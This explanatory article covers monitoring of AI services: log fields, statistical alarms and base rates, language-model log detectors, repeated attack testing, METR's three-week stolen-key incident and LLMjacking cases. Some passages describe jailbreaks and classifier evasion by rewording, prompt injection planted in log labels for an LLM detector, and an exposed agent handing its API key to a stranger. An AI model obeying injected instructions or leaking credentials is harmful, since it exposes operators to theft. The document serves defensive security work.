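# Continuous monitoring of AI services: watching access logs and repeating attack tests

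## Access logs, alarms and repeated attack tests: the basics

Continuous monitoring of an AI service is the security work that continues after launch. The operator, meaning the organisation that runs the service or connects it to its own systems, watches the access log, which records who called the service, when, from where, with which credential and how much the call used or returned. The operator also repeats attack tests, which are authorised attempts to make the system fail, because a safeguard that worked earlier may stop working. Log watching comes from intrusion detection, a branch of computer security that dates back to about 1980. Early work in that field focused on outsiders with stolen passwords and employees who abused genuine ones. Both threats apply to AI services almost unchanged, but an attacker can sometimes also get what they want just by writing to the model.

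### What one request leaves behind

Suppose a shop runs its customer-service assistant on a model hosted by a cloud provider, and a customer asks where a parcel is. The shop's program sends the question to the provider with an API key, a secret string that gives the program access to the service and identifies the account to bill. The model outputs a request for a lookup in the order database, the program runs the lookup, and the model uses the result to write a reply. Several systems handle the customer's request along the way, and each can keep a record of it.

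*Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail*, a manual page for Amazon Web Services' model-hosting service, shows a sample log entry for one model call, dated 30 May 2026. The entry records the user's name and account, the access key's identifier, the caller's network address, the time to the second, the client software, the model (a version of Anthropic's Claude Opus) and a request number. It does not include any of the prompt or how much text went in or out.

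That figure comes from a separate record. Providers count and bill model use in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. (An access token is different. It is a credential that lets one service act in another on a customer's behalf.) Anthropic's *Usage and Cost API* describes token counts that a customer can split by API key, model and workspace, and by minute, hour or day. The counts usually appear within five minutes of the call. Dollar costs are reported only by day, so an alarm that compares one hour's spending with the last has to calculate it from the token counts and the price list.

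The assistant then queries the shop's order database. This makes it an agent, an AI model that uses tools over many steps to take actions such as running code or reading files. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, an open standard for log fields that is still in development, lists what software should record about the query: the tool's name, an identifier for the call, the data source searched, and the type of error if the call failed. Recording the search words, the documents found, and the tool's inputs and results is optional. On default settings, the shop can therefore see that its assistant queried the order database forty times in a minute, but not whose orders it read. To find out how many records were read, the shop has to check the database's own log.

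Usage metadata covers the credential, address, time, model, token counts and errors, while content means the words of prompts, replies and tool results. OpenTelemetry tells software makers to leave content out unless the customer asks for it, because it is bulky and sensitive, costs money to store, may fall under privacy rules and can need different access controls from operational data. Those are good reasons, but although metadata is enough to notice heavy use of a stolen key, it is a poor guide to what that person is doing with the model. A jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should refuse, can be as long as a request for a recipe and cost the same. To catch a jailbreak, an operator must keep the content or run a classifier, a smaller model that scores traffic and flags or blocks what looks harmful.

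Much of this logging is disabled by default. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* describes a fuller log of prompts, replies and token counts for each caller, which is off until the customer enables it. This log does not cover bedrock-mantle, the newer of two addresses for model calls. The ordinary access log records requests there to list the available models, but it leaves out model calls unless the customer enables and pays for that logging. An intruder may therefore run models there without leaving an entry. AWS also warns that searches and detection rules written for the older address will miss activity on the new one, so a team that moved its application but kept its old rules would get no alerts from them.

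Administrative events are logged separately. Anthropic's *Audit Claude Platform activity with the Compliance API* (2026) announced a feed of logins, new API keys, changed settings and file downloads. The feed excludes exchanges with the model and holds nothing from before the customer switched it on. The missing history matters most after a break-in, when investigators want records from the weeks before anyone was suspicious. Anthropic's list of event types also includes its own staff's access to customer data.

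Entries from these logs are far more informative when they are linked. In an attack chain that AWS reconstructs on its security blog, someone tried to create a user called "adm1n" at 15:53 and was refused. At 17:25, the same role ran one of Amazon's models from the same network address. Viewed separately, the first entry could be a colleague's mistake and the second could be ordinary work. Together they show a single incident, in which the unauthorised use of the model came 92 minutes after the first trace.

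### Four kinds of alarm

Large logs are too long for anyone to read in full, so operators set alarms. The simplest is a fixed limit, such as a warning when spending on an API key exceeds $500 in a day. It needs no data on past usage, and anyone can explain why the alarm went off. But it misses any misuse below that amount, and a growing business has to keep raising the limit.

A rule for a known bad sign flags something that legitimate users should never do, such as calling from an address already linked to abuse. The older literature calls this signature detection. According to *Intrusion Detection*, a university lecture (Beznosov, 2012), such rules usually raise very few false alarms but catch only attacks that somebody has already described. Somebody must also keep the list of signs up to date.

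An alarm can instead compare an account's activity with its own past. The baseline is the pattern of past use that counts as normal for an account, key or agent, and an anomaly is activity that departs from the baseline by more than a set amount. An anomaly may be harmless. This kind of alarm can catch misuse that nobody foresaw, including misuse by someone with valid credentials, such as a key thief. But an attacker may train the system to treat the attacker's activity as normal, as Axelsson noted in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000).

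Comparing an account with its peers helps when the account's own history doesn't show what legitimate use looks like. A new key has no history, and a fraudster's account has a baseline made up of misuse. Either may stand out when compared with a few hundred accounts of the same size and trade. Choosing the group is difficult, since a translation firm's normal use will look odd if it is compared with that of dental practices.

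### A spike and a slow rise

The usual measure of distance from a baseline is the z-score:

z = (x − mean) / standard deviation

Here x is today's figure, the mean is the average over the baseline period, and the standard deviation is the typical size of the day-to-day swings. Suppose a key spends $200 a day on average, with a standard deviation of $40. A day at $360 has a z-score of 4, so an operator with a threshold of three gets an alarm. According to Beznosov, the customary thresholds are two and three standard deviations. If the figures follow a bell curve, about 95% of normal days fall within two standard deviations of the mean and about 99.7% within three.

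Now suppose a thief adds a steady $60 a day. Every day scores 1.5, and a threshold of three will not trip on an otherwise average day however long the theft lasts. A threshold just under 1.5 would catch it, at the cost of flagging roughly one normal day in fifteen. A better remedy is to add up the evidence. The cumulative sum, which Bourazas, in *Statistical Process Control*, credits to a 1954 paper by E. S. Page, keeps a running total of departures from the baseline:

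S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − k), with an alarm when S_t exceeds h

The total starts at zero. Each day adds that day's z-score minus an allowance, k, for ordinary variation. The total can't fall below zero, so a run of quiet days can't offset a later theft. With k at 0.5 and h at 5, the $60 theft adds one point a day, and the total passes 5 on the sixth day. The one-day jump to $360 adds only 3.5 points, which then drain away at half a point a day if spending returns to its average. An operator who can spare the small extra effort runs both, because the z-score catches the sharp spike and the cumulative sum catches the lasting moderate rise.

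SAS's *XCHART Statement*, a manual page for statistical software, states that the cumulative sum has an advantage in detecting shifts of 0.5 to 2 standard deviations. The shift caused by the $60 thief falls in this range. JMP's *CUSUM and EWMA Control Charts* explains that the settings k and h control how long the chart takes to signal. Raising either one reduces false alarms but makes the chart slower to signal. A full chart also has a lower half that adds up falls, which can matter because token counts that drop to zero may mean somebody has switched off the logging.

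The wait is part of the detection delay, the time between when misuse starts and when someone recognises it. In the invented case, the delay is six days if someone reads the alarm. When someone stole an API key from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, the delay was three weeks.

Both formulas depend on a sound baseline. If software recalculates the mean from the latest thirty days, the thief's $60 gradually becomes part of it, and after a month the z-score is back at zero. An operator can avoid this by holding the baseline fixed until someone has checked the recent period. The assumption that the data follow a bell curve is even less reliable. A key that is idle for twenty-nine days and used for one large batch job on the thirtieth scores above 5 every month, even though the use is legitimate. Beznosov's list of the weaknesses of statistical alarms includes data that don't fit the assumed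 distribution and alerts that are hard to explain.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an operator monitors 1,000,000 key-days (one key on one day), and thieves use the key on 10 of them. The operator's detector, which is better than most, catches 99% of those 10 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. The 0.1% is the false alarm rate, the share of legitimate activity that a detector flags. It is slightly lower than the rate from flagging only values more than three standard deviations above the mean in perfectly bell-shaped data.

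The detector raises 9.9 true alarms on average, call it 10. It also raises 0.001 × 999,990, or about 1,000, false ones. Of roughly 1,010 alarms, then, about 1% are real. In general, if p is the share of key-days that are compromised, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, Bayes' theorem gives

share of alarms that are real = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Since p is tiny, f decides almost everything:

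| False alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 10 | 50% |

Axelsson made this argument using the example of a small site with a few dozen users, a million audit records a day and two intrusions, each touching ten records. With a detector that misses nothing and a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, two-thirds of the alarms are real. At 1 in 1,000, the share falls to about 2%. The detection rate matters far less. With false alarms at 1 in 100,000, lowering it from 100% to 70% reduces the share of real alarms from 66% to 58%. Axelsson also considered how the one security officer on duty would behave. He had no experiments from computer security, but studies of control rooms in power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most people have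 stopped trusting an alarm by the time half of its alerts are false.

Suppose a second detector has the same error rates but checks a signal unrelated to the first, such as network addresses instead of spending. Run on the 1,010 flagged key-days, it would keep nearly all the true alarms and about one false one, so nine alarms in ten would be real. This is the most that joining logs can do, and results will usually be worse because real signals are seldom unrelated. A new office, for example, produces both new addresses and new spending.

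A longer attack also gives a detector more chances to catch it. Axelsson concedes that his assumption of one brief event per attack fits poorly when the detector is looking for a stolen identity, because the thief keeps leaving traces. If a strict detector has only a one-in-five chance of catching the theft on any given day, and the days are independent, it has an 89% chance of catching it within ten days. The operator gets fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect the theft. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* examines the same tradeoff. It finds that acting on every signal is too costly and that ignoring signals makes the detector useless, and it proposes policies based on waiting times instead.

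### The case against anomaly detection, and language models as a reply

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson addressed the broader question of why hardly anyone seriously used anomaly detectors for network traffic, although researchers had been publishing them for years and machine learning was doing well at recommending products and filtering spam. They argued that a spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary mail and then looks for more of the same, while an anomaly detector learns only from normal traffic and has to recognise something that was not in its training data.

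Errors also do more harm in security. A bad book recommendation is easy to ignore, but a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack may lose the company's data. Traffic varies so much from hour to hour that unusual activity is common, and researchers had little realistic public data for testing detectors. Finally, Sommer and Paxson described a "semantic gap", meaning that a detector flags unusual activity but the analyst still has to find out whether it is harmful.

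"Outside the Closed World" (Sommer and Paxson, 2010) recommends giving anomaly detection a narrow target and a clear idea of the threat. AI services fit this advice fairly well, since the daily spending of one API key is about as narrow a target as monitoring has. There is still a semantic gap between detecting unusual activity and knowing whether it is an attack. Spending on a key can triple because of a theft or a product launch, and the z-score is the same in both cases.

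Language models seem well suited to filling that gap, because they can consider a log entry's context and explain their verdicts. In *From Noise to Signal*, Henshaw and Karmakar (2026) tested three of them on login activity from a small laboratory network. They wrote up 75 scenarios and gave each model a description, seven behavioural cues and a severity scale. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, caught 88.2% of the anomalous scenarios. Wazuh, a rule-based monitoring system, caught 31.4%, and the statistical detector in OpenSearch caught 25.5%. Llama's lead was wider on 20 borderline cases, at 80% against 20% and 15%. Another model, GPT-OSS 20B, gave a usable answer in only 5 of those 20 cases, which would make it too unreliable for an automated pipeline.

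These results are encouraging for misuse that is too mild to trip a rule, but they provide almost no evidence about the base-rate problem. The published percentages imply that 24 of the 75 scenarios were normal and that Llama wrongly flagged 2 of them, Wazuh 1 and OpenSearch none. Two in 24 is about 8%, which on a million key-days would mean over 80,000 false alarms. With only 24 normal cases, the true rate could be much lower or higher. Even OpenSearch, which had no false alarms, could have a true rate above 10%. Supporting a claim of a 0.1% false alarm rate would take about 3,000 normal cases without a single false alarm. Newer and larger models may well do better than an 8-billion-parameter one, but showing this would require that larger test.

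The objection about cost is easier to answer, and *KRONE* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) goes a long way towards answering it. The system, which they built with the technology company ByteDance, sorts log messages by component, action and outcome, and uses those categories to cut long sequences into short pieces. Pattern matching, which takes little compute, clears the pieces that match known normal behaviour. A language model examines the unfamiliar ones and writes an explanation, and it handles only 1.1% to 3.3% of the test data. On three public benchmarks and one set of ByteDance's own logs, the system raised the F1 score, which combines the share of anomalies caught with the share of alarms that are real, from 82.76% for earlier methods to 92.83%. The share of alarms that are real depends on how common anomalies are in the test data, so the score does not carry over to a service where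 one key-day in 100,000 is bad.

Neither study tests its detector against an attacker who knows that a language model reads the log. Such an attacker can sometimes write text into the log. AWS, for example, copies the labels that customers attach to model calls into the record verbatim. That text could contain a prompt injection, which is a set of instructions hidden in content an agent reads and intended to divert it from its user's task.

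### Attack tests and why their results expire

An attack test, also called red teaming, is an authorised attempt by people or software to make a system fail. It is related to the older penetration test, in which a hired team tries to break into an organisation's computers through faulty software, careless settings or weak passwords. A penetration test typically produces a list of vulnerabilities that attackers can exploit reliably until somebody patches them.

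Attack tests on AI services examine the model's behaviour, which is probabilistic. The same attack prompt may fail nine times and work on the tenth. Testers therefore report an attack success rate, the number of successful attempts divided by all attempts. A repair usually lowers this rate without bringing it to zero, and even a low rate can leave a high risk if an attacker keeps trying. At 1.5% per attempt, an attacker who makes a hundred independent attempts has a 78% chance of at least one success.

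The two kinds of test overlap once a model has tools. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) give database injection as an example. It is a classic software flaw that becomes an AI problem when a model writes the database query from a user's sentence. They define a vulnerability as a weakness in design, implementation, integration or operation. By that definition, tests should cover the whole deployed system, including its tools, stored documents and permissions.

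A test result applies to one system, facing certain attackers, in a certain use. It becomes outdated when any of these changes.

Changes to the system are the easiest to see. Fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, can weaken a model's safeguards, and Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list safety regression tests, which repeat earlier tests after a change, among the defences. They also point out that text which is harmless in an isolated chatbot can be dangerous in an agent with permission to write to a database, so a new permission is reason enough to test again, even if the model stays the same. An operator that rents its model may not have made the change itself, since the provider can update the model.

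Attackers learn to get past a classifier by rewording, switching language or swapping characters while keeping the meaning. Testers can replay fixed attacks from a list or use adaptive attacks, which they change in response to the defence. Replaying a list takes little effort and immediately shows whether an update has broken something that used to work. But developers tune their defences against known attacks, so an attack success rate of zero on last year's list is weak evidence that the defences will stop this year's attackers.

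The way people use an AI service can change without anyone deciding to change it. A shop might build an assistant to answer questions about parcels, but then customers start pasting in whole emails. The model is now processing text written by strangers all day, which nobody tested. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviews 136 works on monitoring these systems in service. It concludes that testing before launch cannot cover every situation and that inputs shift away from the training data, so it treats monitoring as an extension of testing.

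A jump in the average length of prompts in the access log is often the earliest hint that use has changed and that the old test results no longer apply. Attack tests can also be used to check the alarms. Because the operator knows in advance the time and credential that a test will leave in the log, the test can show whether any alarm goes off and how long staff take to respond.

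## METR's stolen API key: three weeks of unnoticed spending

METR is an American nonprofit that studies what the most advanced AI agents can do and whether their developers could lose control of them. Donations fund METR, which accepts no money from AI companies but does use "significant free tokens" from them, meaning model use that the companies don't charge for. In March 2026 someone stole an API key that drew on these free credits and used about $600,000 worth in three weeks before METR's staff realised that the traffic wasn't theirs. In a post of 31 August, METR (2026) described the theft and gave three reasons for missing it.

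METR already had extensive monitoring. *How we protect confidential information* (2026), published on 17 February, describes a central system that collects logs from most of METR's platforms and applies detection rules for compromised accounts and unauthorised data access. Software escalates any alert left unresolved for 12 hours. An internal proxy, which relays requests between staff and the models, checks that each request is authorised. An outside auditor had also approved the design of METR's controls as of August 2025. But the audit in METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 1)* (2025) covers the evaluation platform and the proxy, not the sandboxes where developers experiment, and the theft began on a machine even further removed from the audited platform than those sandboxes.

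### A login check that failed open

The machine was a researcher's personal server in Amazon's cloud, used to run agents. The researcher had deliberately put the web application for managing the agents on the public internet, behind a Google login. The application was "vibe-coded", a term for software that an AI model writes from plain-language requests, often with little human review. Its login check failed open, meaning that the application let everyone in when the check broke. No error message revealed the fault. For several days anyone on the internet could reach the agents, and the server also held an API key for METR's account for public models.

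METR suspects that the attacker searched public lists of new websites for names that suggested AI agents. The attacker then asked one of the agents for its API key and got it. They also added a login credential of their own to the server, so repairing the application's login check would not have locked them out.

The damage was limited because the researcher had no access to METR's sensitive data. METR sorts its data and credentials into four levels, and the stolen key belonged to the second lowest, which covers public models. Keys for unreleased models, or for models without their normal safeguards, belong to a higher level, and METR found no sign that the attacker reached any of them. The loss was therefore in model use, which a thief can use up or, as later cases show, resell. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*, points out that the $600,000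 is the commercial value of the credits, not a direct financial loss, because the model's developer had supplied them free.

METR acted quickly once staff recognised that the increase in use was not part of an evaluation. They traced the increase to the server, revoked the researcher's access, shut the server down and kept a copy of it for investigators. They also replaced every credential on the server, wiped the researcher's laptop and alerted the AI company. Calif, METR's security consultant, validated the findings and searched independently for signs of compromise. The investigation found nothing stolen beyond the one key.

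### Three reasons nobody noticed

METR's legitimate use is heavy and irregular. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, lists an assessment of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the public release of METR's software for running evaluations "at massive scale". Token use at such an organisation jumps when an evaluation starts and falls when it ends. These swings raise the standard deviation of its usage, which weakens any alarm that compares an account with its own past. Comparing METR with its peers would hardly have helped, since few organisations with about 30 staff use models on this scale.

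Evaluating unreleased models also produces many odd error messages, including errors about rate limits, the provider's caps on how much a customer may send in a given time. METR's staff knew that many of these errors did not reflect high use. They reasonably stopped paying attention to them, but this made a genuine warning easy to miss. Operators in the control-room studies that Axelsson cited lost trust in their alarms in much the same way.

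METR's second reason is that its internal dashboard did not show all users the data on rate-limited requests. A rate limit can serve as a fixed-limit alarm that the customer doesn't have to set up, because the provider refuses requests above the cap. If refusals pile up while no large evaluation is running, somebody should ask why. METR does not say whether the thief ever hit the cap. If so, colleagues who could have said that the traffic wasn't theirs may not have seen the refusals.

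The third reason is that the credits were free, so METR lacked the simplest alarm, a fixed spending limit. A paying customer usually has a budget and someone who checks the invoices. METR had no bill to limit its use, and at the time there was no way to set a spending limit on keys like this one.

Theft is easier to spot in an account that normally spends little. A month earlier, a thief with a stolen API key ran up about $82,314 in roughly two days at a small software company in Mexico that normally spent about $180 a month on Google's Gemini models, according to Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026). At an even rate, the charges would have passed $500 in under twenty minutes, so almost any limit based on the company's normal spending would have tripped on the first day. METR's thief used less per day, in an account where heavy use was normal.

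Irregular use explains a delay of a few days better than one of three weeks, because evaluations end and the people running them know roughly what they have launched. METR's staff recognised the theft when they saw that the extra use did not belong to any evaluation, and in principle they could have checked this in the first week.

### How soon an alarm could have gone off

METR has not published the account's normal daily use, so this example uses an invented baseline. The theft averaged $600,000 over 21 days, or about $28,600 a day. Suppose legitimate use varies around a steady average with a standard deviation of $15,000 a day. The theft adds about 1.9 standard deviations (28,600 / 15,000), so an alarm set at three standard deviations above the average would not go off on an otherwise average day.

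A cumulative sum with k = 0.5 and h = 5 gains about 1.4 points a day, so it crosses the limit on the fourth day, at 5.6. By then the thief has used about $114,000 in credits. If someone reads the alarm and cancels the key that day, METR keeps the other $486,000.

In practice, legitimate use goes up and down, and a busy day on top of the theft can trip the three-deviation alarm too. A statistics textbook's *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the average wait for both alarms at several sizes of shift, assuming that the readings follow a bell curve. Applied to a theft of $28,600 a day, its figures give these waits:

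| Standard deviation of normal use | Size of the theft | Average wait, cumulative sum | Average wait, three-deviation alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $14,300 | 2 deviations | 4.0 days | 6.3 days |
| $28,600 | 1 deviation | 10.4 days | 43.9 days |
| $57,200 | 0.5 deviations | 38.0 days | 155.2 days |

With the steadiest baseline, the cumulative sum detects the theft a little over two days sooner than the three-deviation alarm, saving about $65,000. With a standard deviation of $28,600, the cumulative sum detects it about halfway through on average, while the three-deviation alarm has less than a 50% chance of going off within the three weeks. With a standard deviation of $57,200, both alarms take longer on average than the whole theft lasted. Swings that large are quite possible at an organisation that didn't notice an extra $28,600 a day. The cumulative sum is faster even though it gives fewer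 false alarms, about one every 465 days compared with one every 370 for the three-deviation alarm.

Even the bottom row of the table overstates how well the alarms would work, because the calculation assumes that daily spending varies independently around a fixed average, and METR had no such stable baseline. An evaluation that adds $28,600 a day for a week produces the same running total as the theft and sets off the same alarm on the fourth day. After a few such false alarms, staff would have good reason to ignore the alarm.

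Estimating the baseline from past data adds another error. The textbook chapter simulates a well-behaved process and finds that the estimated standard deviation is too low about half the time, which makes the limits too narrow and false alarms more frequent. At METR the estimate could easily be too high instead, because a large evaluation in the reference month would inflate it and make a later theft look small.

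An operator with irregular use can spot unusual spending more easily by comparing actual use with planned use. If each evaluation has its own API key and an expected token count, staff can subtract the planned work and monitor the rest, which should be much steadier. A key for one researcher's side project might then have a baseline of a few hundred dollars a day, and $28,600 would stand out on the first day without any statistics.

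### Warnings from outsiders in May

In early May, METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it. The hackers appeared to be after money and may have wanted access to the most advanced models. METR saw them methodically probe its public systems, relying heavily on AI agents to search for weaknesses. They tried passwords in bulk, attempted to obtain access tokens, scanned newly launched services and sent phishing messages to staff.

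Public websites attract automated scans all the time, so operators can seldom tell from a log full of probes that a particular group is targeting them. The tip supplied that missing context, filling the "semantic gap" that Sommer and Paxson described. METR responded by turning off nearly all its public services and internal access to sensitive data while it worked out the extent of the attack, a step few operators would take because of a z-score.

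During the same period, METR's public viewer for evaluation transcripts had a security bug. The viewer accepted database queries, which by default reached only public data, but the bug let users read unpublished evaluation results as well. METR had intended the database to hold only results from non-sensitive models, but some sensitive model output had ended up there by accident. METR took the query service down during the general shutdown and restored it a few days later, still unaware of the bug. It learned of the bug only when an independent security researcher reported it. METR then took the service offline and paid the researcher a bounty.

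The attackers had probed this query service in passing before METR knew about their campaign. METR believes the attackers neither discovered the bug nor saw any private data. To read the sensitive transcripts, they would have had to exploit the bug, pick out the right records and download them without triggering an error message. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on how complete the error records were.

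Outsiders therefore provided both of the warnings that mattered in May. A good bug report includes evidence that staff can check, so it is much quicker to assess than an unexplained rise in token counts. But an operator can't control when a warning arrives, or count on getting one. METR mentions no outside warning about the March theft, although the AI company that supplied the credits was handling the same traffic. The company would have found the theft even harder to spot than METR did, because METR was known for heavy use and the company had no list of METR's planned evaluations.

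### Which changes would have shortened the delay

METR lists the changes it had made by 30 July 2026. Some would have made the March theft less likely but wouldn't have helped anyone notice it. METR tightened its rules about putting its credentials on outside machines, and researchers now need a security review before deploying an application publicly. It has also separated its public applications from its internal systems, hired a security lead and commissioned more attack tests from Calif.

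METR has now set up monitoring for unusual API key use, the measure that most directly addresses the March delay. How many days it would have saved depends on the key's normal use. Monitoring could have caught the theft within a day if only one researcher's agents used the key, but it would have run into the problems in the table above if many evaluations shared it.

METR has also added spend alerts to keys "where possible". According to OpenAI's *Spend limits*, an alert sends a notification and lets traffic continue, while a hard limit makes requests fail once the month's spending reaches a set amount. METR has not named the provider whose credits the thief used, so OpenAI's controls may not have applied to the stolen key. On a busy account, a monthly alert can miss a theft. If legitimate evaluations trigger the alert on the tenth of the month, a theft that starts on the eleventh triggers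 nothing until spending reaches the next alert level, if there is one.

A hard spending cap limits the loss even when nobody is watching. Google introduced monthly caps for individual Gemini projects on 16 March 2026, the same month as the theft. Stephen and Babar (2026), in *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*, warn that enforcement can lag by about ten minutes, and the customer pays for any excess in that time. At the average rate METR's thief spent, that would be about $200. A more serious drawback is that a cap also stops legitimate work, so an evaluator may have to halt a test of an unreleased model halfway through. When a cap is reached, OpenAI returns error 429, the web's standard code for too many requests, along with a more specific code for the spending limit. Staff who had learned to disregard rate-limit errors could easily miss the second code.

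Spending caps may also fail to limit some usage. Anthropic's *Creating and managing Workspaces in the Claude Console* states that customers can limit spending in the workspaces they create, but not in the default one, where only the organisation-wide limit applies. In *Project limits not being respected*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer reported that the company's support staff had confirmed that project limits no longer blocked traffic and only sent notifications. OpenAI's current manual describes hard limits for projects, but an operator that relies on a cap should test it with a small amount first.

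Google has since combined caps with baselines. *Google Cloud adds AI spend caps & early anomaly alerts* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a feature introduced in July that compares each day's costs with the project's history and identifies the three billing items that contributed most to an unusual rise. Identifying those items could save an analyst time, but a baseline built from past spending would still work poorly for a customer like METR.

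METR's work to remove "noise" alerts should make staff more willing to investigate the remaining ones. Wider logging of API use gives them better evidence once they investigate, but they still need something to prompt an investigation.

METR has also shortened the life of its credentials, which limits the losses from a theft even if nobody detects it. A key that expired after seven days would have capped the loss at about $200,000, provided that the thief could not get the next one. In March the thief could have copied any replacement that the researcher stored on the server, because they had their own access to it. If the thief could not get the replacement, their software might keep trying the expired key. Once legitimate programs have switched to the new key, those failed calls are a strong sign of theft even if METR's normal use is irregular, as long as the provider reports them and somebody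 at METR can see them.

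## Stolen cloud credentials used to run AI models

The single API key stolen from METR could only run public models. Many companies instead reach models through the general cloud account that also runs their websites and stores their databases. With a credential for that account, a thief may be able to choose a model, switch it on and run it at the company's expense. Security researchers call this LLMjacking, from "large language model" and "hijacking". *LLMjacking* (Morin, 2026) defines it as the unauthorised use of cloud-hosted models through stolen credentials, programming interfaces or exposed endpoints, which are network addresses where a model accepts requests.

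The thief usually wants computing power and may have no interest in the company's data. In that respect the crime resembles cryptojacking, in which intruders mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines. Some intruders run up the bill just to hurt the victim. The security company CrowdStrike calls this "cost harvesting", according to Shivam (2026), in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*.

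### From stolen logins to a resale trade

Sysdig, a cloud security company, reported the first documented cases in May 2024. Thieves had copied cloud credentials from compromised systems, checked which model services the victims had enabled and tried to run the models. Sysdig estimated that a victim could lose more than $46,000 a day.

Morin, who writes for Sysdig, describes how the thieves' methods developed. They set up reverse proxies, which forward each request with a stolen credential, so that many people could share a pool of hijacked accounts without seeing the credentials. The thieves added DeepSeek-V3 to their targets within days of its release. They also began switching on models that the victim had never enabled.

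By early 2026, researchers had found a marketplace with a brand name and payment options. Pillar Security's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* reports that the marketplace resold access to AI models at 40% to 60% below the normal price. Its operators tested exposed systems an average of two to eight hours after public internet scans had covered them. Pillar, which sells AI security products, infers that the operators were either reading the scan results or running their own scans.

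Resellers of stolen access can undercut any honest competitor because someone else pays for the models, but a low price doesn't prove theft. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) includes an example from the threat-intelligence company Bitsight of a reseller offering GLM, a Chinese model, at $0.053 per million input tokens, 95% below the official price of $1.12. Anyone can download GLM and run it on rented machines, so the reseller may not need a stolen key for it.

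### Mandiant's cases

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated multiple LLMjacking cases in 2026 and published its findings on 2 November in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026). The victims were in finance, retail, technology and transport, in the Americas and Asia Pacific. The main figures, quoted in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026), are fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day and totals of up to $1 million at some organisations before they cut off access. At $100,000 a day, METR's three-week loss would have accumulated in six days.

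Most intruders got in with exposed or stolen cloud credentials. A group that Mandiant tracks as UNC6993 used a misconfigured key for a service account, which identifies a program instead of a person. The group gave itself access to a model and, by Google's figures, quickly ran up more than $100,000 in charges. It also ran a fake sign-up page that asked visitors to paste in data from their session with a genuine AI service. According to The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026), that data contained a live access token. The group didn't need a password or a second login code, because the visitor had already passed both checks.

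The largest published loss involves Jet Night, a storefront that sells an unlimited plan for about $60 a month, while comparable legitimate plans typically cost $100 to $250. Google believes that Jet Night depends on stolen keys. *Google Put Numbers on LLMjacking* (Duggan, 2026) attributes to Jet Night more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours and nearly $1 million in costs passed to one victim. The two figures probably cover different periods, because $1 million in eight hours would be about $2 a call and far more than the $100,000 in one day that Google chose to highlight.

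In several cases the victim had never used the AI service. David (2026), in *LLMjacking*, reports that intruders used stolen keys to switch on services such as Amazon's Bedrock or Google's Gemini API, then ran up the bill within "minutes or hours". Companies that have decided against using AI may therefore still have to monitor their cloud accounts for AI use.

Duggan, whose own company sells threat intelligence, points out that Google doesn't say how many incidents or victims there were, or how much was lost in total. Google selected large cases to publish, so they don't show what a typical victim loses. Mandiant's caseload is probably skewed toward large losses too, since a company that loses $300 a month to a thief is unlikely to hire incident responders, even if it notices.

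### What the audit log shows, stage by stage

An audit log is the cloud provider's access log for the whole account, covering changes to settings and permissions as well as calls to services. In an LLMjacking case, it can contain several warning signs before the attacker starts running up large charges for model use.

The earliest sign is a credential being used from a new location. Software that tests stolen AWS keys commonly starts with GetCallerIdentity, a call that returns the account and user a key belongs to. In *Beyond valid credentials*, McCloskey (2026) found that two credential-harvesting platforms examined by Datadog, a monitoring company, started with this call. Many legitimate programs also make it, so the useful information is in the rest of the log entry, such as where the call came from. A key that has been used from one office server for a year and then appears on a rented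 machine abroad warrants investigation.

The type of credential is another clue. Red Canary's *Cloud Service Hijacking*, a guide last updated in 2025, notes that intruders tend to prefer long-lived keys to temporary ones. The identifiers of AWS's long-lived keys begin with "AKIA", so a company whose programs normally use temporary credentials can set an alarm for any model call made with such a key.

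The attackers' tools next query which models are available. AWS usually logs this as ListFoundationModels. O RLY CYBER (2026), a security news account, adds in its summary of McCloskey's article that the tools repeat these queries across several regions, the geographical areas into which a cloud provider divides its data centres. Some tools also check how much promotional credit the account holds. A finished application is already configured with its model and region, so it has little need to look them up. Developers occasionally run these queries, but seldom in every region within a few seconds.

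The thief may then need to get permission to use the models. Shivam recounts a May 2026 case from CrowdStrike's annual threat report in which an intruder with a long-lived key was at first refused access to the models. The intruder obtained temporary credentials, raised their permissions and completed the access requirements in the administrative console. These steps can leave a refused call, a new credential, a change of permissions and a newly enabled model in the log. Any one of these could be routine administration, but all four from one identity in a short time would be hard to explain innocently, and they would appear before the thief had spent anything.

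*Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that Mandiant advises companies to treat any unauthorised activation of a model service as a critical security incident. This is good advice because activation is rare. A company might enable a few models a year, so staff would have few alarms to check even if every activation raised one.

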